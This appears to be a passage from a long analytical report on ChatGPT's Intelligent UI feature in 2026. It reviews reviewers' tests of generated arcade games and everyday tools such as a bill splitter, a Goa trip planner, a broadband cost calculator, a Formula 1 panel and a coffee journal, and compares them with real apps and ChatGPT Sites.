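As Karo pointed out, this is a correlation and not direct evidence about Intelligent UI. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need only a short answer, and people might click less after those questions anyway. The summaries in the study were also text. A calculator could satisfy users more than a summary does, or it could make them curious about where its numbers came from.

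Karo's argument seems strongest when ChatGPT needs no source, as with a bill splitter, which requires only arithmetic. The website that used to offer one would lose the visit and have no claim to a citation, since ChatGPT took nothing from it. A chart of newsletter subscribers, by contrast, depends on figures that somebody collected, so there is at least a writer to credit.

Figures from before the launch support Karo's assumption that presentation matters. Pachal (2026), in *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge*, reported that on 7 May OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handles links. Visits from ChatGPT to other websites rose by 157% overnight and were still at that level in August. But the increase also shows that OpenAI can send websites more visitors when it chooses to, and a well-placed link in a generated chart might do the same.

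Most sites had little traffic from ChatGPT to lose. *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top* (Jarboe, 2026) reports, using data from the measurement company Similarweb, that 95% of the clicks out of ChatGPT went to a handful of sites. For other sites, the greater risk would be that people stop searching on Google because ChatGPT has already given them a tool. Jarboe's title suggests that this had not happened on a large scale by July, when people seemed to be using AI search in addition to Google.

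Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reported that ChatGPT's citations of some major publishers fell by up to 90% in November, while the publishers' positions in Google held steady. Core updates are Google's broad changes to how it ranks pages. Nothing in the reported figures connects the drop to Intelligent UI, which had launched a few weeks earlier. A change in how ChatGPT selects its sources could produce the same drop even if every answer were plain text.

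A better check on Karo's prediction would compare visits to simple calculator websites with visits to websites that publish articles on the same subjects, before and after 7 October. If generated tools are replacing visits as Karo expects, the calculator sites should lose a larger share of their visitors.

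## How well did it make playable games?

OpenAI had mentioned a simple retro game among the things Intelligent UI could make. Two weeks after the launch, the reviewer Becca Caddy tried five games for TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now create games you can play right inside a conversation*, published on 21 October 2026. Caddy asked for Snake, Tetris, Space Invaders, Pac-Man and Pong, then for a new version of each with a different look or different rules.

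A game is harder to generate than a calculator. A calculator only has to work out a result when the user changes a number, while an arcade game has to run continuously. Many times a second, it reads the player's controls, moves everything on the screen, checks for collisions, updates the score and draws the next frame. A mistake in any of those steps tends to show within a minute or so.

Caddy's article seems to be the only published hands-on test of games made with Intelligent UI, at least in English, so what follows is one person's experience of playing them. *I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI* (Pathak, 2026) tested everyday apps instead. Caddy returned to the feature for TechRadar in November, but built six practical tools rather than more arcade remakes.

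### Snake and Tetris

In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards food without hitting the walls or its own body. Caddy's prompt was "Create a playable version of the classic Snake game directly inside this conversation." ChatGPT produced a recognisable game at the first attempt, with responsive controls and a speed slider Caddy had not requested. Caddy found it fun for a couple of games.

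The new version of Snake was meant to have a neon cyberpunk look, moving obstacles, power-ups and a speed increase every five points. This time ChatGPT replied with code instead of a game, but it made the game playable in the conversation after Caddy asked whether it could. Caddy liked the colours and thought the additions made Snake more challenging, but did not mention whether the speed rose every five points.

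An extra prompt is a minor inconvenience to a reviewer who knows what the feature can do, but someone who had never seen a playable answer might have taken the code for the final result and given up. It is unclear why ChatGPT gave code first. Caddy described the second prompt without quoting it, so it may have left out the words "inside this conversation". But the Space Invaders prompt also left them out, and Caddy reported no such trouble with it.

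This Snake is also different from the one some ChatGPT users had already seen. According to Képernyőidő's *Unatkozol, amíg képet generál a ChatGPT?* (2026), a Hungarian report, OpenAI added Snake on 8 September for users to play while ChatGPT makes a picture. That game is ready-made, so it isn't evidence of how well GPT-6 writes games.

Caddy expected Tetris to be buggier because so much more is going on. The program has to rotate each falling piece, stop it from overlapping the blocks below, remove any complete row and drop everything above it. ChatGPT got this right from the start, and the controls were intuitive.

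For the new version, Caddy wanted the rules to change every time the player cleared a line. The board might rotate, odd shapes might appear, or a special power might destroy part of the grid. ChatGPT did this, which made a game that is usually about getting into a rhythm somewhat less predictable. But Caddy had only suggested those twists, so almost any rule change after a cleared line would have met the request.

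### Space Invaders

ChatGPT's Space Invaders looked and played like the original, in which the player shoots at rows of descending aliens. Caddy then set the most ambitious task of the test, asking for a game in which the player could fight the aliens or negotiate with them. Decisions between rounds would unlock weapons, stop an invasion or make the next attack worse.

ChatGPT named the result First Contact. Caddy had noticed that most of the earlier names contained "chaos" or "chaotic", and loved this one. Caddy also enjoyed the idea of the game, but never got past the first level and so couldn't test whether the decisions between rounds worked.

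Caddy blamed poor alien-fighting skills, but the game could equally have been too hard, since nobody had tested it and adjusted the difficulty before Caddy played. Caddy could have reached the untested part by asking ChatGPT for weaker aliens or a version that began at the second round.

### Pac-Man

Caddy's favourite was the Pac-Man game, which ChatGPT called Maze Muncher. It was responsive and had the familiar play of collecting things and avoiding enemies. Caddy has always adored Pac-Man, which may have influenced this preference.

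The new version moved to a haunted 1980s arcade, with a little ghost hunter as the hero. Each time the player collected ten orbs, the game was supposed to add a surprise, such as shifting walls, a new passage or an extra ghost. Temporary power-ups would let the player chase the ghosts. ChatGPT included the surprises, but new ghosts and secret passages appeared from the start. The game was also very fast. Caddy still found it easy to control and "genuinely fun to play".

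A common programming mistake could cause this. Programmers often write "every ten orbs" as a check on whether the number of orbs collected divides evenly by ten, and zero does. Unless the program excludes zero, it can release a surprise before the player has collected anything, and it will release many if it repeats the check each time it redraws the screen. Collecting the first orb would then stop the surprises until the tenth. The model may instead have used a timer, in which case the surprises would keep coming whatever the player did. Caddy didn't look into the cause, but a player could tell the two apart in half a minute by collecting one orb and waiting.

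### Pong

Pong, with two paddles and one ball, is probably the simplest of the five games. Caddy called ChatGPT's version "really solid". It had easy controls and a choice of easy, normal or hard difficulty.

The difficulty settings matter because Pong is no fun if the player can't win. A computer opponent that always moves its paddle to the height of the ball takes only a line or two of code, but it never misses. A good Pong needs an opponent that is a bit slow or sometimes wrong. Caddy asked only for a fully playable version, so the model added the settings without being told to.

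Caddy then asked for a more chaotic Pong in which every point triggered a random change, and suggested a ball that splits, smaller paddles, altered gravity and an obstacle at mid-court. Randomness makes such a game slower to check. If the program picked among those four changes with equal chances, a player would need a little over eight points, on average, to see them all. Someone who stopped after three points could easily miss a change that didn't work.

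### Running, following the prompt and being fun

Caddy's verdicts combine three judgements that sometimes differ. Intelligent UI did best on the most basic one, whether the game ran. All five original requests produced a working game, and the neon Snake needed only one more prompt.

ChatGPT was less consistent at following instructions. The Tetris rules changed when they should have, but the surprises in the haunted maze didn't meet the condition Caddy had set, and nobody knows whether the later rounds of First Contact worked as instructed. Caddy enjoyed the maze anyway, but the same mistake would be more annoying to a teacher whose quiz gave a bonus round before the first question instead of after every ten correct answers.

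Researchers who study generated games make these judgements separately. *RTSGameBench* (2026), a paper on real-time strategy games, checks whether a game launches and, separately, whether the behaviour the user asked for occurs during play. Human raters judge how well the game fits the request, whether it is fun and balanced, and whether it seems complete. The paper also warns that victory and defeat may arise only in particular situations, so a single play-through can miss them. Caddy had this problem with the aliens.

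A game can also run properly and still be dull. The programmer Lex Toumbourou spent part of 2026 making a fighting game for a nephew, Aiden, who had drawn five heroes and twelve villains for it. Toumbourou recalled in *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (2026) that the version finished in June worked but "wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes". A newer model later used the drawings to make a game that Toumbourou found a lot of fun.

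Ratings from an August contest for browser games made with AI suggest the same. In *Top ranked games in the AI Browser Game Jam 4* (2026), the overall winner, Plug & Prosper, ranked first for graphics, audio, theme and use of AI, but eleventh for fun. Only ten people rated it, so its exact rank doesn't mean much, but they evidently judged how well the game was made separately from how enjoyable it was.

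Caddy's enjoyment is evidence that Intelligent UI can make enjoyable games, and most of these games seem to have been entertaining for a few minutes. It is unclear whether anyone would open Maze Muncher again the following week, and some of the pleasure probably came from the novelty of seeing a chatbot make a game.

### Why the classics are an easy case

The word "Tetris" in a prompt specifies a set of shapes, a board, a way of scoring and a way of losing, all of which people have described many times. Programmers have been writing their own versions for decades, so a language model has probably seen a lot of code for the game. A participant in the forum thread *Games built using AI and the Processing API* made this objection to another set of AI-made games, writing that prompts that amount to "build Pacman" deserve "limited admiration" and don't test how powerful the technology is.

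Models could write simple playable games long before Intelligent UI. Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT successor creates entire video games in minutes*, reported that people with no coding experience were making Pong and Snake with GPT-4 the day after OpenAI unveiled it. Theill later had a model write a collection of simple games, each from a single prompt, and only Tetris needed a second try. Theill's prompts were much more detailed than Caddy's. The one for Pong specified the keys for both paddles, the bounce off the walls, the scoring, and buttons to pause and restart. Caddy got a good Pong from one sentence, and it appeared in the conversation, whereas Theill had asked for a web page in a separate file. The convenience of making Pong has therefore improved more obviously since 2023 than models' basic ability to write it.

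A less famous game can be much harder to recreate. In TechRadar's *I asked AI to recreate my classic 1980s platform game*, another of the site's writers found that Claude, a rival AI model from Anthropic, could make a classic arcade game in minutes. The writer then asked it to recreate a game of their own, which a computer magazine had printed in 1989 for readers to type in. The game had only three controls (left, right and jump) and its rules were hardly more complicated than those of Pac-Man, but Claude "failed miserably". This was probably because few people had written about the game or copied it, so the writer had to explain everything that the name Pac-Man would have conveyed.

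Caddy's altered versions are better evidence than the straight remakes because probably few existing programs let players settle Space Invaders by negotiation, though each version was still based on a game whose basic rules the model had already learned well. All the reported problems occurred in these altered versions.

Remakes also invite comparison with the original, which is usually easy to find. In September, before Intelligent UI came out, the games site Kotaku published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Lets People Remake Existing Games, But Worse* (Haddick, 2026), a commentary on the copies of well-known games that people were making with the model. Its main complaint was that the copies were worse than the originals. Caddy asked whether ChatGPT could remake a game at all, which is a fair question two weeks after a launch, but a player who just wants Tetris can already get it elsewhere.

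### What a harder test would ask

For a harder test, the tester would choose an original game and write down its rules before anyone plays. The rules would define how to win and how to lose, so that the tester could deliberately do each. *Mage* (2026), a test of how well models write small games, uses 26 types of goal for this purpose, including racing, collecting, hiding and connecting things. Because the conditions for winning and losing are explicit, its researchers can check much of the result automatically, without an expert to judge every game.

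The tester should also ask for repairs. *AI GameStore* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 100 games based on existing ones. A program looked for bugs, then a person played each game and told the model what to improve. The games took 4.7 rounds of changes on average, at about two minutes a round. Caddy was strict by comparison, since the article mentions only one repair, which made the neon Snake playable. If Caddy had pointed out the problem with the orb counter, ChatGPT might have fixed it straight away, or it might have broken something else. For someone who wants a particular game, how well ChatGPT makes repairs matters at least as much as the quality of its first attempt.

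More players would help too. *AAAWorld* (2026) covers 1,001 games modelled on titles from Steam, the online shop for PC games. People have to play a generated version before rating how close it comes to the original's quality. The main study collected 11,794 ratings of 979 playable versions, or about twelve for each. A dozen people playing First Contact would soon have shown whether the first level was too hard or Caddy was just bad at the game.

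The programmer Simon Willison has already written prompts of a more suitable size. *Chirp Pong* (Willison, 2026) describes a variant of Pong that Claude built for two phones, which exchange game updates by chirping. In a simpler game, Tree Appreciator, the player has to spot three small differences between two computer-generated trees. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) explains that Tree Appreciator took one prompt in Claude's ordinary chat and no corrections. Willison thought that models had long been able to make something that looks like a game, but had only that month become able to make one that is fun to play.

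Willison's impression was that GPT-6 Astra could build games but had a weaker sense of fun than Claude Opus 5.5. That doesn't show how well Intelligent UI makes games, because the feature doesn't work with Astra in ChatGPT. Anyone with access to the feature could test this by pasting Willison's tree prompt into the Chat tab. The prompt doesn't ask for a famous game that the model could copy, and the player would know within a few minutes whether the differences were there and whether looking for them was fun.

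## Which everyday tools and plans did reviewers find useful?

Reviewers who gave ChatGPT everyday jobs tended to like tools they would need only once, such as one for splitting a dinner bill or planning a long weekend. In a 2 November 2026 article for the technology site Android Authority, Khamosh Pathak tried four jobs and was pleased with a bill splitter and a trip planner. The other two tools, for following Formula 1 and brewing coffee, were meant for repeated use and were less successful.

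Two more tests appeared on 7 November, from the Greek technology site Techmaniacs and from Becca Caddy, who had tested the games for TechRadar. All three articles predate GPT-6.2.

Pathak could compare the feature with Claude's artifacts, which are interactive pages that Claude builds on request. Pathak usually prefers Claude and had used artifacts to make a budgeting tool and a dashboard for a share portfolio. Pathak found them useful but "big, clunky", and wrote that they required a $20 subscription. This experience made Pathak less likely to be impressed just because a chatbot could produce interactive controls.

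### The bill splitter

OpenAI had used a bill splitter as one of its examples, and Pathak thought it was a good one. ChatGPT made a clean version in a couple of seconds, and Pathak reported no faults with it. The user could add a tip, choose the number of people and set custom shares.

But Pathak wondered who needed the bill splitter, calling it "table stakes" for AI, the minimum one would expect. With Apple's Siri, users can already choose what they had from a photo of the bill and pay for that part. Pathak saw ChatGPT's version as an alternative for people who don't want to use Apple Cash (Apple's payment service) or an app full of ads.

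Siri's approach suits a dinner where some people didn't share everything on the bill. Suppose six people run up a bill of 240, including 60 for wine that two of them did not drink, and add a 15% tip. An equal split is 46 each. If only the four drinkers pay for the wine, they owe 51.75 each and the other two owe 34.50 each. Custom shares can record those amounts, but someone has to calculate them first, whereas a tool that assigns items to people also does the calculation.

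ChatGPT could presumably build a bill splitter with a separate box for the wine if someone asked for one. Groups can agree on any rule they like, so custom rules would be a better reason to generate a splitter instead of downloading one. Pathak described only the ordinary version, which existing apps already handle.

A bill splitter is at least easy to check, because the shares have to add up to the bill plus the tip. The usual small problem is rounding. A bill of 100 split three ways comes to 33.33 each, which leaves a penny unpaid. Six people looking at the same bill would probably notice a larger mistake.

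### Three days of eating in Goa

Pathak also asked ChatGPT to plan a three-day, food-focused trip to Goa, a small state on India's west coast. The reply had three tabs and questions for refining the plan. Each day had a timetable with details about the places, suggestions for what to order, and a checkmark for each completed activity.

ChatGPT asked which areas Pathak wanted to visit and what to do there, used the answers to revise the itinerary, then offered a budgeting tool for two people. Pathak particularly liked the questions and found the budgeting tool very useful. Pathak was used to getting trip plans from Google's Gemini as long blocks of text with bullet points, photos and links.

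Asking about areas makes sense for Goa, which is roughly 100 kilometres from north to south. A plan that only listed the state's best restaurants could have a visitor spending much of a short trip in a car. But a chatbot can also ask about areas in plain text, so some of what Pathak liked may come from GPT-6 being good at planning trips, with the tabs and checkmarks making the result easier to read.

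Pathak reviewed the plan but did not report taking the trip. Reading the plan is enough to judge whether the answer is pleasant to use, but not whether the restaurants are open or the timetable is realistic. Many of Goa's beach restaurants close for the monsoon, from about June to September, so a plan that works in December could fail in July. A reviewer could check much of this from home by looking up opening hours and driving times between stops.

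The checkmarks are mainly useful during the trip. Pathak found that entries in the coffee tool lasted only for the current session. If the checkmarks work the same way, a traveller could lose Friday's by Saturday.

### Comparing broadband offers in Greece

The Turkish and Indian reports at launch mostly summarised OpenAI's announcement. A month later, Koumpouras (2026) tested the feature for Techmaniacs in *Το δωρεάν εργαλείο του ChatGPT δημιουργεί εφαρμογές στη στιγμή για όλους στην Ελλάδα* ("ChatGPT's free tool creates apps instantly for everyone in Greece"). At Koumpouras's request, ChatGPT built an interactive calculator to compare the cost of two telecoms offers, one from Telekom and one from ΔΕΗ Fiber, the broadband service of Greece's Public Power Corporation.

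Broadband offers are awkward to compare because the monthly price is only part of the cost. Techmaniacs had advertised the ΔΕΗ offer to its readers as including 24 months of free telephony and three free monthly payments. The prices in the following example are invented. Offer A costs 30 a month with the first three months free, and offer B costs 27 a month with no discount. After n months the customer has paid

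offer A = 30 × (n − 3)

offer B = 27 × n

for any n of at least three. Over 24 months A is cheaper, at 630 against 648. The two are equal at 30 months, and by 36 months B is cheaper, at 972 against 990. A text answer that compared only the two-year totals would be correct, but a customer who usually stays with a provider for years would get the wrong advice from it. With a calculator, the customer can change the number of months and see the order reverse.

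Koumpouras advised readers to give ChatGPT exact figures if they wanted accurate results. In this example, a small error could change the answer. If B really costs 26 a month, its two-year total is 624 and it beats A. ChatGPT might find last month's price or miss a connection fee. Users can avoid such errors by copying the prices from the two offers, but then they have done the more tedious part of the comparison themselves.

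Koumpouras also had ChatGPT make an interactive app for interior decoration and counted it as a success. The advice about exact figures probably matters here too, because a sofa ten centimetres too wide for the wall can look fine on a screen. Trying out colours and styles doesn't need measurements.

### Asking for a tool, or letting ChatGPT decide

In October, Caddy had found most of ChatGPT's games fun. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now build custom apps for you in seconds*, Caddy tried six tasks, ranging from holiday planners to moral dilemmas, to see whether ChatGPT could also make tools that were "genuinely helpful rather than just entertaining". Caddy noted that users can ask for something specific or let ChatGPT decide how to present the information.

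The reviewers' requests tested different abilities. Koumpouras asked for an interactive calculator, which tested whether ChatGPT could build one. By Pathak's description, the Goa request was only for a trip plan, and ChatGPT added the tabs and budgeting tool on its own. It also offered to build the brewing companion in the coffee test. Requests like these also test whether ChatGPT recognises when an interactive tool would be useful, which OpenAI says it trained the models to do. However, Pathak didn't quote the prompts, so their wording may have hinted at an interactive answer.

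The American radio host Kim Komando (2026), in *Make ChatGPT build you a calculator instead of giving you a lecture*, encouraged people to use the feature by asking for things to "click and drag", such as forms, charts and checklists. This is advice rather than a test, but it is sensible if ChatGPT sometimes fails to make something interactive when it would help. People who have never heard of Intelligent UI won't know to ask, so its usefulness to them depends almost entirely on ChatGPT using it at the right times without being asked.

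That choice is much harder for a moral dilemma than for a holiday. There is no total to calculate, and a tool that scored each option would need someone to pick the weights. If the model picked them, the user could mistake its opinion for a calculated result. A more modest tool could let the user change one fact at a time. For example, someone deciding whether to report a colleague for padding expenses could see whether their view changed when the sum went from 20 to 2,000, or when the colleague had a sick child. The user would still judge each case, and the controls would only make it quicker to go through them.

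### What the useful answers had in common

In Pathak's and Koumpouras's tests, the useful tools tended to let people change a few numbers. The bill splitter let them change the tip and the number of diners, and a cost calculator lets them change prices. Pathak liked the visual calculator in the coffee tool, despite the tool's serious faults, and could imagine asking for a one-off recipe guide for a particular coffee.

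Pathak also liked answers that divided a lot of material into parts, such as the tabs in the Goa plan and the steps in the coffee recipe. OpenAI used the same approach in a demonstration that taught mahjong. According to a Ukrainian report on the launch, *ChatGPT навчився створювати міні-додатки прямо в чаті* ("ChatGPT has learned to create mini apps right in the chat") (Internetua, 2026), ChatGPT showed pictures of the tiles in categories that the user could flick through.

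Follow-up questions were important only in the Goa test. Sliders are prominent in descriptions of the feature, and Caddy mentioned them as one possibility, but Pathak did not single them out in any of the four tools. Pathak described the interactive answers as "mostly tabs, tables, and questions" and still thought they helped.

Tabs, like the buttons in OpenAI's bicycle demonstration, only control what is shown, so little can go wrong beyond the text. A brewing timer has to keep running after the user presses start, and Pathak's never worked. Reviewers preferred simple tools, perhaps partly because ChatGPT could build them reliably.

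### Which tools saved the user another prompt?

An interactive answer can spare users the follow-up question that Tom's Guide complained about at launch, if the question is about something they can change on the screen. Someone comparing five contract lengths might send five messages to a text chatbot, or send just one to get an interactive calculator and then use that. Adding a third provider would take another message either way, unless the calculator has a space for it.

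By this measure the broadband calculator is probably the most useful of the tools, because few people know exactly how long they will keep a contract. The bill splitter is less useful, because most groups split a bill once and ChatGPT can do the sum in a single line of text. The tool is better when the details are still changing, such as when someone joins for dessert or the group can't agree on the tip.

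The Goa plan probably did not save any exchanges, since ChatGPT asked questions, Pathak answered them, and a second itinerary followed. But Pathak did not have to think of the right questions, which is arguably harder than typing them. A first-time visitor to Goa may not realise that the choice of area matters until someone asks. Similarly, Pathak got the budgeting tool without having to request it.

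Neither Pathak nor Koumpouras reported counting messages or repeating the task with a text answer for comparison. A researcher could easily make the comparison by asking half of a group of volunteers to plan a trip with interactive answers and the other half with text, then recording how many messages each person sent and how long they took. Time matters because someone could send a single prompt and then spend ten minutes working out what the buttons do.

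How long a tool takes to make also affects how useful it is. Caswell (2026), in *I tested ChatGPT's new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, built a website for organising family life, a bigger job than any of these tools, and said this takes about 15 minutes. That is a reasonable wait for something a household might use all year, but too long for a group waiting to pay for dinner. Pathak's bill splitter, which is needed only until the bill is paid, was ready in a couple of seconds.

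## Where did the generated tools fall short of real apps?

Pathak's other two requests were for tools to use repeatedly, one for following Formula 1 and one for making morning coffee. ChatGPT's versions looked finished, but neither could do the job of an app. Pathak's screenshots have the date 19 October in their file names, so the tests probably took place within two weeks of the launch, although the article appeared on 2 November.

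### The Formula 1 tool

Pathak follows Formula 1 casually and uses apps and websites to keep up with news, results and standings. When asked for a Formula 1 app, ChatGPT produced a sleek panel with the schedule, the next race and some news.

The panel "just felt incomplete" to Pathak. It listed only the top three of the 22 drivers in the 2026 championship and sent Pathak to the official website for the rest and for the full schedule. That may be enough for a casual fan who only wants to know who is leading, but it doesn't help anyone who supports a driver outside the top three.

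According to small print at the end, the tool would not update itself, so Pathak would have to run the prompt again the following week. A single race can make the standings out of date. Suppose the leader has 300 points and the next driver has 290. If the second driver wins the next race, for 25 points, and the leader finishes fourth, for 12, the second driver leads 315 to 312, but the previous week's panel would still show the wrong driver in front.

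Running the prompt again is also a poor substitute for an update. When a sports app updates, the numbers change and the rest of the screen stays the same. When a user repeats a prompt, ChatGPT composes a new answer, which may put the standings under a different tab, leave out the news or introduce a new mistake. Pathak concluded that Formula 1 apps and professional app developers were safe, "at least for now".

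### The brewing companion

Pathak makes coffee every morning with an AeroPress (a hand-pressed brewer) or by pouring water through a filter, usually following a set recipe. For beans that need different treatment, such as a heavily processed or fermented Colombian coffee, Pathak normally uploads a photo of the coffee to Claude or Gemini and asks for a recipe.

ChatGPT offered to build a whole brewing companion, which Pathak found quite impressive at first glance. It had preset options based on the coffee, variables Pathak could adjust by hand, and a journal for tasting notes. But the timer didn't work, even after ChatGPT rebuilt the tool. The journal was easy to fill in but kept entries only for the current session.

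Pathak did like the visual calculator and the recipe steps, which need only the information in the answer and no record of earlier use. If a recipe uses 16 grams of water for each gram of coffee, 15 grams of coffee need 240 grams of water, whatever the user brewed the day before. The journal, however, is useful only if it keeps earlier entries.

For regular use, Pathak would choose a dedicated app such as BrewLog, or spend some time "vibe-coding" a custom tool (describing it to an AI model that writes the code).

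### Five different faults

Pathak's complaints concern five things people normally expect from an app. A more capable model could fix some of these problems, but the others depend on what OpenAI builds around the model.

| Fault | Where it appeared | What an app needs | What would have to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete content | Formula 1 standings and schedule | All the data, and a layout with room for it | Mostly the model's output |
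| Broken function | Coffee timer | Code that does what the button promises | The model's output, with automatic testing |
| No persistence | Coffee journal | Storage linked to the tool and its user | The product |
| No automatic updating | Formula 1 tool | A data source and something to trigger each update | The product |
| No single place for earlier tools | The feature in general | A list from which the user can reopen them | The product |

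### What a better model could fix

The missing drivers are probably the easiest fault to fix. A table of 22 names and scores is short, and ChatGPT could evidently locate the full standings, since it sent Pathak there. It may have shortened the list to three drivers as a summary, or the page it used may have shown only three. Asking for the complete table might have solved the problem, but Pathak doesn't mention trying this.

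A timer is also a small program. When the user presses start, it records the time, then repeatedly compares the current time with that record and redraws the display. A careful programmer calculates the difference instead of adding one every second, because browsers often slow down pages that are out of view, and a timer that only counted could lose time. Pathak's timer had a more basic fault, such as a start button with no code behind it or a display that never redrew.

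ChatGPT can generate things that keep running, as Caddy's arcade games did, so the fault was probably specific to this timer. Two failures in a row suggest that such faults may not be rare. If ChatGPT got one timer in ten wrong, two independent failures in a row would happen only about once in a hundred tries. But the model could have carried the faulty code into the rebuilt version, so the two failures may not have been independent.

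Automatic testing could catch such a fault before the user does. A program would press start, wait two seconds and check that the display had changed. But the test takes time, and OpenAI designed its compiler to show an interface while the model is still writing it. OpenAI would have to wait to show the timer until the test finished, or risk letting someone use a broken one.

### What the journal would need

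For a journal to last, the tool has to save each entry outside the answer, recognise the user when they return, load their entries, and let them delete entries. A language model can write the code for these steps, but the code can't keep the entries unless the product provides somewhere to store them.

OpenAI could keep the data in the user's browser or on its own servers. Browser storage is simpler, but notes made on a phone would not appear on a laptop, and clearing the browser's data could erase them. Server storage could make entries available across devices, but OpenAI would then hold whatever people typed into their tools. That matters much more for a household budget or a diary of symptoms than for coffee notes.

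Saving data is also harder for generated tools than for a fixed feature. OpenAI's flashcards, which ChatGPT saves automatically, all have the same basic structure, so the developers can plan for it once. But the model creates a coffee journal's structure when it writes the tool, so one version might record a "rating" out of five and the next a "score" out of ten. After a rebuild like Pathak's, the new tool would need some way to read the entries the old one saved.

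Until generated tools can save data, ChatGPT can avoid implying that they do. It warned Pathak that the Formula 1 tool would not update, but Pathak mentions no such warning about the journal. If there was none, ChatGPT offered a place for lasting notes without explaining that they would disappear. It could have left the journal out or put a warning above it without needing a database. People who want to keep their notes can type them into the conversation as ordinary messages, which stay in the chat history.

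Pathak doesn't say exactly when a session ends. Users need to know whether they'll lose their entries when they close the browser or when they briefly switch to another conversation, which would be much more annoying.

### Updating and finding a tool again

RuntimeWire had reported code for widgets that refresh, but Pathak's Formula 1 tool evidently could not refresh. A tool that refreshed only when the user opened it could show current standings, but it could not notify the user of a result.

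OpenAI already offers scheduled tasks in ChatGPT, so a fan might be able to schedule the Formula 1 prompt for every Monday morning. Each run would presumably still produce a new answer rather than update the old panel.

Pathak also complained that there was "no single repository" for reaching all the mini apps quickly. To reopen a calculator made three weeks ago, a user has to remember which conversation it was in, find that conversation and scroll to the right answer, whereas a phone app opens with one tap.

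OpenAI has something close to a repository for other material. Its *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT* explains that people can find files they uploaded and reuse them in a new chat, or download a presentation they made in an earlier one. Since 1 October, users have also been able to save products there as favourites. Adding generated tools to the same list looks like a modest change, but it would help with only one of the faults, because a saved Formula 1 panel would be easier to find and still be out of date.

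### Pathak's verdict

The article's headline calls the feature "not ready for prime time". Pathak wanted to know whether Intelligent UI could replace some small apps or was just a fancier way of showing the same answers, and decided that it was not close to replacing them. Pathak thinks much of an app's usefulness comes from "built-in memory, object permanence, and reliability". Object permanence, a child psychology term for knowing that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, here means that a tool should still be there when its user comes back.

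Pathak suggested "Interactive Answers" as a more realistic name and thought people who expected only that would find the feature useful. ChatGPT organised dense information well, and Pathak's Goa trip plan succeeded on those terms.

OpenAI's own descriptions are closer to Pathak's term than to an app store. OpenAI writes in its help article that Intelligent UI can "combine text, visuals, and interactive elements when useful", and in its launch note it promised tools for use "directly in the conversation". It does not promise in either that a tool will last. "Mini app" is the reviewers' term, and some of the boldest predictions about replacing software came from commentators such as Siegler and 24/7 Wall St.

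This makes the verdict less damaging to the feature as OpenAI described it, but it doesn't excuse all the faults. A timer should work even if the user needs it only once. ChatGPT suggested the brewing companion, so Pathak could reasonably expect to use it for more than one cup. Whether the missing storage and updates matter depends more on what the user expected, since someone who wants tonight's standings loses nothing if the panel is wrong in a week.

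Pathak's evidence also comes from only four requests by one person, so it shows that these faults occurred but not how often ChatGPT makes a broken timer. The limits on storage and updating probably apply more widely, because they seem to come from the product rather than from a fault in one piece of code.

### The comparison with Claude and Gemini

Pathak had already made lasting tools with Claude. Pathak keeps "tinkering with" the budgeting tool, so it's evidently possible to return to it and change it, which wasn't the case with the brewing companion. But this doesn't show whether Claude saves the figures a user types in, and Pathak doesn't say whether the portfolio dashboards fetch new share prices, which go out of date much faster than Formula 1 standings.

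The article does not describe giving Claude the Formula 1 or coffee request, so it is unclear whether Claude would have made a working timer and a fuller table. Pathak's preference for Claude is based on months of varied use, while the complaints about ChatGPT come from a short test of a new feature.

The comparison with Gemini is narrower still. Pathak contrasted ChatGPT's interactive, tabbed trip plan with the long text that Gemini usually returns, but doesn't mention trying Google's Generative Interface on the Goa request. A fairer comparison would give all three products the same prompts on the same day, then reopen each result a week later.

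### OpenAI's other option, Sites

OpenAI has a separate product, ChatGPT Sites, for people who want a tool to last. OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites* describes how to build interactive websites and "lightweight apps" by telling ChatGPT what they should do. Each Site can have a database of up to 10 GB, enough for about five million long tasting notes if each takes up two kilobytes.

Sites addresses all three product faults from Pathak's tests. Its database can store journal entries. Owners can set up recurring schedules that run on OpenAI's servers, so a Formula 1 Site could check for new standings every Monday, provided the scheduled task can reach the data. The sidebar lists all of a user's Sites. OpenAI announced the schedules on 29 September, eight days before it launched Intelligent UI, and on 15 October it removed the fixed limit on how many Sites a Plus or Pro subscriber can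 create.

*ChatGPT sites*, OpenAI's guide to Sites, suggests using the product to make trackers, dashboards and calculators. OpenAI also lists calculators as an example for Intelligent UI, so a user can't always tell from the type of tool which product to choose. How long they will need the tool is a better basis for choosing. A loan calculator for one decision fits in a chat, while one that a team consults every month is worth making into a Site.

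A Site takes more effort to make. On the web, the user has to start in Work instead of the Chat tab, mention a website or Sites in the prompt, review a preview and deploy the site. Building and editing also count towards the user's Codex allowance, while Intelligent UI has no quota of its own. Someone who asks for coffee advice in Chat and accepts ChatGPT's offer of a brewing companion may never learn that a more durable version was possible. ChatGPT could mention Sites whenever a request seems to need storage.

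Pathak liked that Intelligent UI is free for everyone, but making Sites, OpenAI's more lasting alternative, requires at least a Plus subscription. Free and Go users can still keep flashcards, which OpenAI saves on every plan.

Sites also need some of the same upkeep as real apps. Restoring an earlier version of a Site brings back its code but not its data, and Sites have no built-in way to back up the database and uploaded files together and restore them to a new Site. OpenAI advises anyone whose Site saves records to submit a sample entry, reload the page, and check that the entry is still there, a test the coffee journal might well have failed. A model also writes the code for a Site, so a Site could still have a broken timer or a table with three drivers.

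### Changes by early December

In its release notes from the launch to 30 October, OpenAI announced no storage, automatic updating or list of saved tools for Intelligent UI. Its help article on the models didn't mention these abilities either, and the article's description of the feature barely changed between 31 October and 5 December, though OpenAI could have improved the feature without updating that page.

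Only one of the article's instructions for Intelligent UI changed, the one about the "Layout and visuals" setting. By December, OpenAI was instead telling users who wanted fewer visual elements to choose "Simple" under "Visual answers" in the Personalization settings.

The arrival of GPT-6.2 in Chat is more relevant to Pathak's complaints, because a newer model may write a working timer or include all 22 drivers without being asked. Anyone with access could check both in a few minutes. Testing the journal would require saving a note, closing ChatGPT and coming back the next morning.

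## Do users want interactive answers?

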